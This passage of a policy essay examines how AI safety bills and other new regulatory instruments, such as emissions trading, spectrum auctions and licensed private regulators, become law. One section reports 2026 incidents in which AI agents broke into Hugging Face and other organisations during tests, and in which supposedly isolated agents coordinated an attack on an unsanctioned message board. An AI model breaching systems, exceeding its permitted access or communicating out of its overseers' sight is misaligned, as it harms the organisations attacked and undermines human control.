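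The Illinois case does not show whether the tool or the subject had the greater effect, because the second bill also introduced race. Colorado's experience suggests that the subject may matter more. A mild 2021 law that had insurers test their own algorithms for discrimination passed on a party-line vote. A much tougher 2022 measure that paused purchases of facial recognition tools by schools and police won more Republican support. Twelve advocacy groups and ten insurance associations had fought over the insurance bill, with no academics present. Six academics backed the facial recognition bill, and only two industry witnesses opposed it.

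All these laws passed, so the study cannot show which tools caused a bill to fail. The laws also predate ChatGPT, and none regulates a frontier developer. Jacobson and colleagues expect AI companies to coordinate their lobbying more than they did then, and the companies soon did so in California.

### Companies as entrepreneurs

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) argue in *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* that the largest technology firms do more than Kingdon's category of policy entrepreneur covers. An ordinary entrepreneur might publicise a problem or promote a solution in one field. The technology firms are active in all three of Kingdon's streams, at every stage from agenda-setting to implementation, and across many fields at once. They can also change how policy windows open, while other entrepreneurs can only wait for one to open.

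Frontier AI developers, for example, run many of the tests that reveal dangerous capabilities, so they influence what counts as a problem. They invented the safety framework as a voluntary document before any legislature required one, which put a ready-made solution into the policy stream. They also have unusual access to politicians. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023; 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

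Khanal and colleagues present the "super policy entrepreneur" as an ideal type, a deliberately pure description against which to compare real companies. They do not measure how often companies get the policies they want, and they accept that institutions and politics limit them. In an August 2026 feature from the National University of Singapore, Taeihagh adds that public backlash can still block the companies. The companies also disagree with one another, which matters when a legislator needs support from at least one of them.

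### What California vetoed and what it kept

California first tried a strong bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 after circulating an outline the previous September. Three advocacy groups sponsored it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

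OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did many investors and academics. Anthropic first asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Wiener removed a proposed new regulator, and both houses passed the amended bill comfortably. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

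Newsom also asked three experts to lead a study of what the state should do instead. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The result, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared that June. It took no position on any bill, but its principle of "trust but verify" came with a fairly specific set of tools:

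- public information about developers' safety practices and testing
- legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models
- assessment by third parties
- a system for reporting harm after release
- thresholds that officials can revise or replace.

This was what Kingdon calls softening up, since the report gave a governor who had rejected one bill a respectable reason to sign another. Bommasani and colleagues also warned that early choices create lasting path dependence, and they used the history of the internet to argue for acting while policy windows are open. None of their eight principles proposes competing private regulators, although Hadfield was one of the draft's reviewers.

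Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the report closely. It passed without a disaster first, but the political stream had shifted. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in September Anthropic endorsed SB 53. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. That bill was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was, and would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that made it much more like SB 53. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

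| Instrument | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Yes | No | No |
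| Identity checks on customers renting large computing clusters | Yes | No | No |
| New oversight body | A board to update definitions and guidance | No | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

Newsom's stated objection does not explain this pattern, because SB 53 focuses even more on the biggest companies. It keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The most generous explanation is Casper and colleagues' point that a crude threshold does less damage when crossing it cannot block a release. A less generous one is that the companies could tolerate having to publish documents.

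The tools that survived required relatively little of the companies. Jacobson and colleagues saw the same thing in Illinois and Idaho, where light measures served as a "lowest common denominator". Familiarity does not fully explain which tools survived. Disclosure and incident reporting, which did, are among the oldest techniques in regulation, and the shutdown requirement, which Kaminski had found missing from earlier AI laws, was dropped again. But annual audits and bans on selling unreasonably dangerous products are just as familiar, and neither survived in either state.

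Cost to the regulated companies therefore explains the outcome better than the instrument's age does. The two are related, since legislators need more time to understand an unfamiliar tool and opponents can more easily make it sound alarming. But if cost matters most, a new instrument that companies welcome may have a better chance of adoption than an old one they fear. Ball attempts to design such a new instrument by proposing to protect developers from certain lawsuits in return for outside oversight. California and New York are too few cases to establish a rule, and Illinois has since adopted the annual audits they left out.

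### The attacks of 2026

In July 2026, the problem stream changed abruptly when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. METR, which evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Warnings about this kind of behaviour had previously relied mostly on laboratory demonstrations and forecasts, but now there were identifiable victims.

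On 9 September, OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters. Three days later, Amodei proposed slowing the pace of development. But President Trump rejected new guardrails, and Axios reported him saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president.

The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September reflects both pressures. It came ten weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. American public companies have long used the same three devices to keep their accounts accurate, and Congress strengthened all of them after Enron. The White House needed something quickly, so it used devices that corporate lawyers already knew.

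California had a newer instrument available in SB 813. Newsom signed it in the same month, but McNerney had introduced it in early 2025, so the attacks cannot explain its basic idea. They may have helped with its timing, although it could have passed without them. The sequence fits Kingdon's account, in which a solution can exist before the event that makes it attractive.

People still disagree about how to describe the attacks. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the systems were following instructions, which frames the problem as one of careless companies and suits the consumer law his agency enforces. People who see agents escaping control have a stronger case for rules on what developers do before release. More facts about the logs will not settle the dispute by themselves, because both sides can accept the same facts and still want different policy tools.

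### Ideas, advocates or political will

People who want stronger instruments disagree about what is in short supply. Hadfield complains that most work on AI governance debates which rules to impose and neglects the legal infrastructure for producing them, which implies a shortage of ideas. Kingdon's model gives this some support. If a policy window lasts a few months and a new instrument takes years to develop, policymakers in a crisis can choose only from what people worked on beforehand.

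Others think there are plenty of ideas and too few people promoting them. They call a policy "orphaned" if researchers have published it but nobody has taken it to a legislator. Lists of orphaned policies have included a clause committing AI companies to share extraordinary profits, a government waiver letting competitors discuss safety without breaking antitrust law, compulsory insurance, and an international hotline for AI emergencies. They count three or four researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, though the two jobs are hard to tell apart. Most of the people making this argument are advocates, who would gain if donors accepted it.

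Researchers proposed the hotline in a 2024 paper, and in September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a similar channel with China for AI incidents. Nothing shows that the paper led to the channel, but the idea was already available. Insurance is a less convincing example of an orphaned policy. Its supporters had not worked out how much cover a developer should carry, what a policy could exclude, or who would pay if a huge claim bankrupted the insurer. An advocate cannot answer those questions by arranging more meetings, so some orphaned policies need more research.

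A third group thinks that what is missing is political will. Its best evidence is that governments and companies neglect measures that are already well understood. Screening orders of synthetic DNA has had support for years, including in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but by mid-2026 the United States still did not require it. SaferAI, which rates how developers manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that combined the best practices already in use across the industry would score 59%. The remaining 41 points are also for measures that SaferAI's criteria already cover, although some may be hard to carry out.

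If the problem is a lack of political will, more advocacy of the usual kind won't necessarily solve it, as Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who shares many of the advocates' concerns, argues in two essays. Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the policy window ChatGPT opened in late 2022 was too small for advocates' ambitions. Rules aimed at future dangers impose costs immediately and show benefits later, if ever. Some advocates had also damaged their credibility by making AI-assisted pathogens sound more imminent than later evidence supported. SB 1047 failed, and the opposition that had organised against it would mobilise faster next time. Leicht thinks advocates should have concentrated on building AI safety institutes, which gain expertise and trust while attracting fewer opponents.

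Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, adds that the AI safety movement lacks the usual sources of political leverage. Voters support safety rules in polls but rarely rank them among their priorities. Neither American party has made them part of its platform. Quiet bipartisan deals, which Leicht calls "Secret Congress", work only for cheap measures, and many safety proposals are not cheap. He warns against renaming AI safety as "AI security" while keeping the same demands, because politicians will notice. He also advises against "poisoned" wins, such as state laws whose flaws opponents could blame on the movement for years.

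Later events have supported Leicht's view of the opposition. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed after Leicht's warnings about state legislation, though both were cheap enough to fit his account of what can succeed. His preferred alternative may also be less neutral than he hoped. The Trump administration renamed the American safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the survey by Jacobson and colleagues had already found Republicans reluctant to expand government expertise on AI.

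The reason an instrument has not been adopted probably differs from one instrument to another. California and New York knew how to require audits and chose not to, so a shortage of ideas does not explain why they have no such requirement. More advocates might have helped, and so might an event like the Hugging Face attack, had one happened a year earlier. Compulsory insurance has a different problem, because a legislature that wanted it would still have to find someone able to set the price.

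## How new instruments became law in other fields

Emissions trading and spectrum auctions began as academic proposals and became standard policy tools. Under emissions trading, a government limits total emissions of a pollutant and lets companies buy and sell the right to emit it. In a spectrum auction, a government sells licences to use radio frequencies instead of choosing who gets them.

Both ideas come from the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in a 1959 journal article that the United States should sell radio licences. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) recounts that the journal's editors thought the article was wrong about harmful side effects and invited a correction. Coase instead extended his argument from radio interference to harmful effects in general in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960).

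### Emissions trading

Coase treated pollution as a dispute over who may use a resource, such as clean air. If the law makes clear who holds the right and the parties can bargain easily, they can trade until the right reaches whoever values it most. But a power plant cannot easily bargain with everyone downwind. In *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968), the Canadian economist John Dales proposed a more practical version, in which the government would decide how much pollution to allow, issue rights that added up to that amount, and let polluters trade them.

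Suppose two power plants each emit 100 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, and the government wants to cut the total to 140 tons. Plant A can cut its emissions for $200 a ton by burning cleaner coal, while Plant B needs new equipment that costs $600 per ton cut. The government could order each plant to cut 30 tons. Or it could give each plant 70 allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, and let the plants trade them for, say, $400 each.

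| | Equal cuts | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A's cut | 30 tons for $6,000 | 60 tons for $12,000 |
| Plant B's cut | 30 tons for $18,000 | None |
| B's payment to A | None | $12,000 for 30 allowances |
| Net cost to A | $6,000 | $0 |
| Net cost to B | $18,000 | $12,000 |
| Total cost | $24,000 | $12,000 |
| Remaining emissions | 140 tons | 140 tons |

Any price between $200 and $600 leaves both plants better off. The government doesn't need to know what cuts cost each plant, but it must measure emissions accurately, or B could save money by under-reporting. Trading would save nothing if cuts cost both plants the same.

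The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried parts of emissions trading in the 1970s. The Clean Air Act could have stopped companies from building factories in areas with dirty air. From 1976, the EPA let them build if they got existing plants to cut emissions by more than the new factory would add. In 1979, it began letting a company meet one combined limit for several smokestacks. In *Policy instruments as innovation in governance*, Voß counts using such openings in existing rules among the key factors in the development of emissions trading.

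In the 1980s, the EPA used trading to phase out leaded petrol. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that lead disappeared faster than expected and that trading saved about $250 million a year.

Congress created the sulphur dioxide market in 1990 to reduce acid rain, with large majorities of both parties in favour. Trading began in 1995 with the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units. In 2000, it expanded to about 3,200 units under a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Companies could save unused allowances for later years. They had to monitor emissions continuously and pay $2,000 for every ton they emitted beyond their allowances, and nearly all of them complied.

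The government gave most of the allowances away. Selling them would have raised money to reduce other taxes, but the power companies would have fought a sale. Free allowances also let legislators reward particular states and companies for their support without increasing total pollution.

Power plants' emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though coal-fired generation grew by 25%. Schmalensee and Stavins put the savings from trading at 15% to 90% of the cost of conventional regulation. The range is wide partly because researchers compared trading with different alternatives. Requiring every plant to install the same equipment would presumably have cost much more than a flexible limit on emissions.

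Rail deregulation, as well as trading, reduced sulphur emissions. After Congress deregulated rail freight in 1976 and 1980, the cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power plants in the Midwest fell by more than half, so some plants would have switched to this coal without any law on acid rain. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early cuts to rail deregulation and two-thirds to the trading programme.

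The main benefit, better human health, was also not the one Congress had in mind. People breathed in fewer fine particles, while lakes and forests recovered more slowly than expected. Estimates put the total benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, more than 95% of them from better health, against costs of $2 billion at most. Trading made the cut in pollution cheaper, but the benefits came from the cut itself, which the government could also have ordered without a market.

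Schmalensee was an economic adviser to President George H. W. Bush when Congress passed the law, and Stavins had directed a study that promoted the idea, so neither is impartial. But they are frank about how the market ended. The 1990 law did not let the EPA lower the cap as evidence of the harm to health grew. President George W. Bush failed to get a lower cap through Congress, so in 2005 the EPA issued a rule that made plants in many eastern states surrender extra allowances for each ton they emitted. Partly as a result, allowance prices rose above $1,200 that year.

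In July 2008, a federal appeals court struck down the rule because the EPA had ignored each state's duty not to pollute its neighbours. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The EPA's 2011 replacement sharply limited trading between states, and by the 2012 auction an allowance cost 56 cents. The market had collapsed, but emissions had kept falling, reaching 5.1 million tons in 2010.

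Emissions trading had lost much of its political support by then. Republican administrations had developed it, but only 4% of House Republicans voted for a 2009 bill to apply it to carbon dioxide. Opponents called the bill "cap-and-tax", and the Senate abandoned its version the next year.

### Spectrum auctions

From 1927, American regulators gave free radio licences to the applicants they thought would best serve the public interest. Leo Herzel, a law student, proposed auctions in 1951 after reading a book about how a socialist economy could use prices. Coase made a fuller case for them in 1959. Owners already sold their stations with the licences included, so licences had a market price, but the public received none of it.

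When Coase presented the idea to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1959, a commissioner began by asking whether it was all a big joke. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, commissioned a detailed plan from Coase and two other economists in 1962 and then withheld it until 1995. In the 1970s, two FCC commissioners said auctions were as likely to be adopted as the Easter Bunny was to win a famous horse race.

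*Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett 1998) lists more than two dozen failed proposals between 1927 and 1992 to charge for the spectrum. Hazlett argues that policymakers understood what they would lose by using prices, whereas Coase thought they had never seriously considered the idea. A station that depended on officials for a valuable free licence had reason to avoid offending them, which gave politicians an influence over programmes that the First Amendment denied them directly. The government could still have secured public-interest programming, the benefit that defenders claimed for the old system, by attaching the same conditions to licences it sold. Hazlett's explanation also fits the 1993 law, in which Congress allowed auctions for mobile phone licences but not for broadcasting.

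Congress had tried lotteries first. Nearly 400,000 applications arrived for about 1,400 mobile phone licences, many from companies that existed mainly on paper. Hazlett estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on the process. By 1993, what Kingdon calls a policy window had opened, because the government had visibly given away a fortune through the lotteries, mobile phones were overtaking broadcasting in economic importance, and the new Clinton administration wanted revenue.

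The FCC had a year to hold its first auction. Early proposals would have sold the licences one at a time, "like a cattle auction", as the economist Robert Wilson recalled in Stanford News' *The bid picture*. This works badly when licences are worth more together, as they are to a phone company that wants to cover adjoining regions. *The Greatest Auction in History*, by McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie, gives the example of a bidder who would pay $1 for either of two licences alone but $3 for the pair. It might pay $2 for the first, expecting the second to cost $1. Once it owns the first, the second is worth another $2, so it could end up paying $4 for a pair worth $3. A cautious bidder would avoid this risk by bidding low, and might lose licences that it would have put to the best use.

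Wilson and Paul Milgrom, and separately Preston McAfee, proposed selling all the licences at once over many rounds. Bidders would see the highest bid on every licence after each round and could switch to others if prices rose too far. However, every bidder would prefer to wait and watch the rest. Milgrom and Wilson solved this with an activity rule. Under a 50% rule, for example, a company hoping to win 12 licences must hold the highest bid or make a new one on at least six of them in each round. The FCC raised the percentage as the auction went on. This design reduced but did not remove the risk of winning only half of a pair, because companies still could not make a single bid for a package. In 2008, Britain adopted a design that allowed package bids.

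The first American spectrum auction, in July 1994, sold ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million. By April 1996, winning bids totalled more than $20 billion. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), which awarded Milgrom and Wilson that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes the early proceeds as twice the forecast. The FCC never received some of the money, because it had let small businesses pay in instalments and several went bankrupt. *Spectrum auction note*, by the consultancy CEPA, puts the total since 1994 at more than $230 billion.

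Revenue is an imperfect measure of success, since a government could raise even more by selling one company a monopoly. Congress mainly wanted the spectrum to be used efficiently. Auctions had a clear advantage over lotteries for this purpose, because in a lottery the company that can use a licence best gets it only by luck.

McAfee and colleagues think it helped that the FCC had never held an auction and so had no existing method to defend. Agencies rarely replace a method that works moderately well. The Department of the Interior, for example, kept selling offshore oil tracts by simultaneous sealed bids, a method McAfee and colleagues consider flawed. McAfee advised a bidder and McMillan advised the FCC, so they too were judging their own work.

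### Instrument constituencies

Emissions trading and auctions created jobs for people who knew how to run them. Voß and Simons (2014), in *Instrument Constituencies and the Supply Side of Policy Innovation*, call a group that sustains a policy instrument and is sustained by it an "instrument constituency". Its members can include academics, officials, consultants and practitioners, according to Piross (2024) in *Instrument constituencies in the policy process*. They do not have to share beliefs. A broker who trades allowances and an official who keeps the register may disagree about climate change, but both would need other work if the market closed. Voß and Simons therefore distinguish an instrument's promise to solve a public problem from its promise of new positions for the people involved.

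An instrument's constituency has a reason to look for new problems it might solve. *Innovation processes in governance* (Voß 2007) traces emissions trading from American air pollution policy to European climate policy and finds that it developed partly independently of the problems it was supposed to address. The first Bush administration promoted international trading in carbon dioxide, which the European Union at first resisted. In 2003, the EU adopted a carbon market that Schmalensee and Stavins, writing in 2012, called by far the world's largest. Emissions trading had been new to Congress in 1990, but by 2003 European officials could draw on an existing model and people who knew how to run it.

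A constituency may also keep an instrument in use for reasons other than its results. Mann warns that conservation trading has gained a political momentum of its own and that its supporters' account of neutral learning from experience is incomplete.

Voß and Simons's idea also seems to fit auctions, which they did not study. In 1985, Evan Kwerel, an FCC economist, co-wrote a paper on using auctions, and he was still at the agency to lead the planning after Congress agreed to them. Milgrom later led the team that advised the FCC on its 2017 auction, in which the agency bought channels from television stations for $10.1 billion and sold mobile internet licences for $19.8 billion. Dozens of countries now use versions of the auction designs, so a government that adopts one today is copying a familiar tool.

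### From idea to law

| | Emissions trading | Spectrum auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Published proposal | 1968 (Dales) | 1951 (Herzel) |
| Early trial | 1976 (EPA) | 1989 (New Zealand) |
| US law | 1990 | 1993 |
| First use under that law | 1995 | 1994 |
| Years from proposal to law | 22 | 42 |

Measured from Coase's articles instead, the delays were 30 years for emissions trading and 34 for auctions. Economists worked out the auction rules in about a year once Congress had asked for them, so design accounted for little of that delay. Emissions trading spent much longer in partial trials. New Zealand's early auctions were both a precedent and a warning for the FCC. They charged each winner the second-highest bid, and John McMillan later described a firm that bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6.

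In both cases, officials could measure what they were allocating, in tons of gas or bands of frequencies. The government also already controlled access through pollution limits and radio licences, so it could change the terms of access without creating a new regulator. Both instruments had organised supporters, and the government ran trials or small sales of each before the largest ones.

Both instruments also spared the companies most able to block them. Power companies received free allowances, and broadcasters and other existing licensees kept their licenses. This fits the pattern in California and New York, where the tools that survived were the ones that cost companies least. But two successes cannot show that these conditions are enough for a new instrument to become law, because other proposals may have met them all and failed.

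Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. Officials can count chips and training compute, but compute indicates danger much less reliably than tons of sulphur dioxide indicate pollution, and one developer's extra caution cannot offset a catastrophe caused by another. The leading developers are few and easy to identify, but the United States has no general permit for training or releasing a model, so it has no permit terms to change. Regulatory sandboxes could provide small trials, though most evidence on private auditors still comes from other industries. A constituency is forming among government institutes, evaluators such as METR and prospective auditors under SB 813, all of whom would gain work if outside assessment became routine. Hadfield proposed competing private regulators in 2016, ten years before SB 813, and California adopted only a voluntary part of the proposal. Ten years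 is quick compared with emissions trading and auctions, but several generations of frontier models appeared in that time.

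## Licensed private regulators, from the proposal to California's law

Hadfield and Clark first released their plan for private regulators of AI in December 2019, when Clark still worked at OpenAI. California enacted the closest equivalent in September 2026, in two laws that recognise private AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. This is a large omission because regulators in the original plan get their income and much of their authority from the duty to hire them.

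### How a regulatory market works

The plan involves a government, the companies it wants to regulate, and private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits. It works in five steps.

1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices that put protected groups at an unjustified disadvantage.
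2. Private regulators apply for licences. Each must show that its methods achieve the outcome, and the government licenses several of them.
3. The government requires every company in the field to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator. Companies compare price and efficiency, and may switch.
4. The regulator supervises its clients. It can write rules, monitor compliance and impose fines, using powers that come partly from the contract and partly from the government.
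5. The government keeps auditing the regulators. If one falls short of the outcome, the government can suspend its licence, attach conditions or revoke it.

Private regulators compete for customers, who will often prefer a lenient regulator, so the public depends on the fifth step. A threat to revoke a regulator's licence is believable only if its clients can switch to another. Hadfield and Clark therefore want governments to make switching easy and perhaps to cap each regulator's market share.

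Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier AI is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The aim is to stop people from using models to make biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would judge license applicants by the broad principle that their tests should give high confidence that even a skilled attacker could not get the model to help produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" means, re-examine licensees often at first, and make the requirements more specific as they learned. Hadfield and Clark expect nonprofits that already test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, to grow into this role or become businesses.

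Officials can measure success at preventing car accidents by counting them, but they cannot do that for a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose that one regulator's clients run a 1% chance of disaster each year and another's run a 0.1% chance. Five years will pass without a disaster about 95% of the time for the first and 99.5% of the time for the second, so a clean record hardly helps officials tell the two regulators apart. In the red-teaming example, a licence would in practice depend on the experts' opinion of a regulator's methods. The government would need fewer specialists than if it tested every model itself, but they would have to be good enough to judge the testers.

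### The argument for private firms

Hadfield and Clark argue mainly that private regulators could attract the investment needed to invent new ways of overseeing AI. They cite a 2024 estimate that only 2% of AI research was about safety. They also think AI is too fast and complex for regulators to oversee without AI tools of their own. A private regulator of banks, for instance, might write software that constantly samples a bank's transactions. Someone has to pay to develop such tools before knowing whether they will work. Venture capitalists routinely do this and can fund several rival methods at once, which government agencies can rarely do even if they hire good engineers. A compulsory market would also give safety researchers at AI companies a reason to leave and start their own firms. At present, the companies develop many of the testing methods and decide what counts as a good result.

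Finance offers some support for this argument. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments demanded far more reports and stress tests from banks, and private firms responded with software that automated much of the work. But this software mostly helped banks comply more cheaply, rather than exposing violations they would rather hide. Inspect, a free software framework for testing models, is a counterexample to the claim that governments are bad at building such tools. Britain's AI Security Institute created it, and outside organisations also use it.

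Private regulators could work across borders more easily than agencies can. Governments spent twenty years from 1992 trying to harmonise their medical device rules, and failed. In a regulatory market, they wouldn't have to agree, because each could license whichever regulators it trusted. In Hadfield and Clark's illustration, a facial recognition company gains entry to Canada and Japan by hiring a regulator that audits training data. A rival gains entry to Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates by hiring a regulator that tests the finished system.

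Frontier AI may be too small a market for this to work well. If six developers divided their business equally among three regulators, each would have two clients. Losing one would cost a regulator half its income, so it would be reluctant to fail either of them. Regulators that also served the banks and hospitals that use AI would depend less on any one client, but they might know less about how developers train frontier models.

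### How to pay the regulators

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used a mathematical model to study what would make private regulators do a good job. Their method, evolutionary game theory, assumes that players try out strategies and copy those that earn the most. The players are 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, and a government outside the game decides how to reward the regulators.

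A regulator moves first. It can invest in good staff and tools and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example, or it can save the money and catch nobody. The companies see its choice before deciding how to behave. They can develop AI safely under any regulator, only under a good one, or not at all. A company that skips safety work develops its AI faster and is more likely to win the market, but it risks a disaster. If a regulator catches the company, it makes the company slow down.

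The government can offer a bounty, which pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. Or it can offer what Bova and colleagues call "vigilant incentives", which pay every regulator but take the money back from one that missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. In the example, good regulation costs 1 unit more than bad regulation, and the government's payment is 1.2 units. These are a regulator's average earnings:

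| How companies behave | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: bad regulator | Vigilant: good regulator | Vigilant: bad regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safely, but only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Always safely | −1 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Always unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The top row shows why bounties fail. A good regulator deters its clients from behaving unsafely, so it spends 1 unit, catches nobody and earns nothing. Regulators learn to stop investing, and the companies go back to behaving unsafely. Under vigilant incentives, the good regulator keeps its 1.2 units, for a profit of 0.2, while the bad one loses the payment because it failed to notice its clients behaving unsafely.

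For this to work, the payment must satisfy

payment > extra cost of good regulation ÷ (1 − *p*<sup>2</sup>)

where *p* is the chance that a bad regulator catches an unsafe company. The chance is squared because the model has two companies competing with each other, and the regulator has to catch both to keep its money. If bad regulators catch nobody, any payment above 1 is enough. If they caught half of the unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, because a bad regulator would keep the money a quarter of the time.

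The other rows show the limits of vigilant incentives. If companies are always safe, a bad regulator earns one unit more than a good one, and regulators become complacent. If companies are always unsafe, a good regulator loses money because it catches both companies only 36% of the time. Bova and colleagues accept that some regulators will slacken. They note that a government must be able to discover what a regulator missed, so it would need to monitor frontier companies independently. They also warn against rewards that work like bounties, such as a public ranking of regulators by the number of violations they catch.

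Bova and colleagues compared the market with a government that inspects companies itself and is equally good at catching them. The government prevented more unsafe behaviour because its effort never slackened. The market was better at leaving companies alone when the risk was too low to justify slowing them down, because regulators then gave up. But they also found that over-regulation matters much less when an accident would do great harm to outsiders. For the worst risks of frontier AI, their model therefore seems to favour direct regulation, unless private regulators would catch violations that an agency would miss. Hadfield and Clark believe they would, but the model cannot test this because it assumes equal skill.

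### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

Under Ball's voluntary version, a frontier developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse if a government-authorised private body confirmed that it met a heightened standard of care. The protection would not cover civil rights or consumer protection claims. Ball also did not extend the plan to self-driving cars or robots, which he thought existing law suited reasonably well.

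Making participation voluntary is meant to discipline the private bodies as well as the developers. If a private body demanded pointless paperwork, developers could leave and risk liability in court. Private bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they exchanged it directly. In his newsletter, Ball added that a developer would lose its protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and that the government could revoke the licence of a private body that ignored violations.

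Victims would lose some of their ability to sue. Suppose someone uses a certified model to disable a hospital's computers and patients suffer. The attacker may be abroad or penniless, and the certificate would stop the patients from suing the developer, the only party able to pay. Ball's supporters could reply that courts often refuse to hold a manufacturer responsible for a stranger's crime, so the patients might have lost anyway. But the protection attracts developers only to the extent that it blocks claims victims could have won, so if these claims would fail anyway, few developers would go to much trouble to get certified.

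Ball would let the private bodies compete on technical standards as well as on cost. Hadfield and Clark would have the government fix the outcome, so that regulators could not win customers by demanding less safety. Under Ball's proposal, if every certificate gives the same protection, a developer has good reason to choose the easiest one to get. Ball relies on government oversight to prevent this, which requires officials who can tell a demanding standard from a weak one. But he also argues that governments are poorly placed to set such standards themselves. Judging standards is easier than writing them, but a government poorly placed to write them would still have some trouble judging them.

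Careless developers might also decline to join. They could still be sued, but a lawsuit is a weak threat to a small company with few assets.

### How SB 813 changed

A Senate floor analysis from January 2026 names Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, as the source of SB 813. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper. The bill began as a proposal about how long occupational therapists should keep patients' records. In 2025, a scheme much like Ball's replaced that text, and legislators dismantled the scheme over the following year and a half.

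| Version | Private body | What the developer gains in court | Role of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI version, 2025 | A "multistakeholder regulatory organization" certifies models | A defence against liability | The Attorney General designates the organisations for three years at a time |
| Later in 2025 | The same | A presumption that it took reasonable care | The Attorney General also sets minimum requirements and conflict-of-interest rules |
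| January 2026 | An independent verification organization (IVO) | No defence or presumption | A new state commission designates IVOs |
| Mid-2026 | AI auditors, some of which qualify as IVOs | No defence or presumption | The commission also writes safety standards |
| Signed, September 2026 | AI auditors, some of which qualify as IVOs | The audit is relevant evidence | An existing agency designates IVOs |

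The first version of the bill gave developers more protection than Ball had proposed. According to legislative digests reprinted by CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, certification was a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage caused by the model, whether or not a customer had misused it. The bill also required each private body to submit a plan for reducing specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and models that act autonomously, and to withdraw certification from any model that stopped meeting its requirements.

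Legislators first weakened the defence to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. Then they removed it. They also reduced the private bodies' role and, for a while, expanded the state's. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version in which the new commission would write minimum standards, based on existing law, and advanced standards for developers that wanted to do substantially better. The final text dropped the commission and both sets of standards.

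A change to one definition had a similar effect. An earlier draft described the audits as checks on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The signed law refers instead to a company's internal controls, processes and systems, so an auditor may find that the company follows good procedures without deciding whether its model is safe.

Hadfield and Clark's proposal would require companies to join the system, while Ball's would reward them for joining. California's law dropped the reward and did not make joining mandatory.

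### What California enacted

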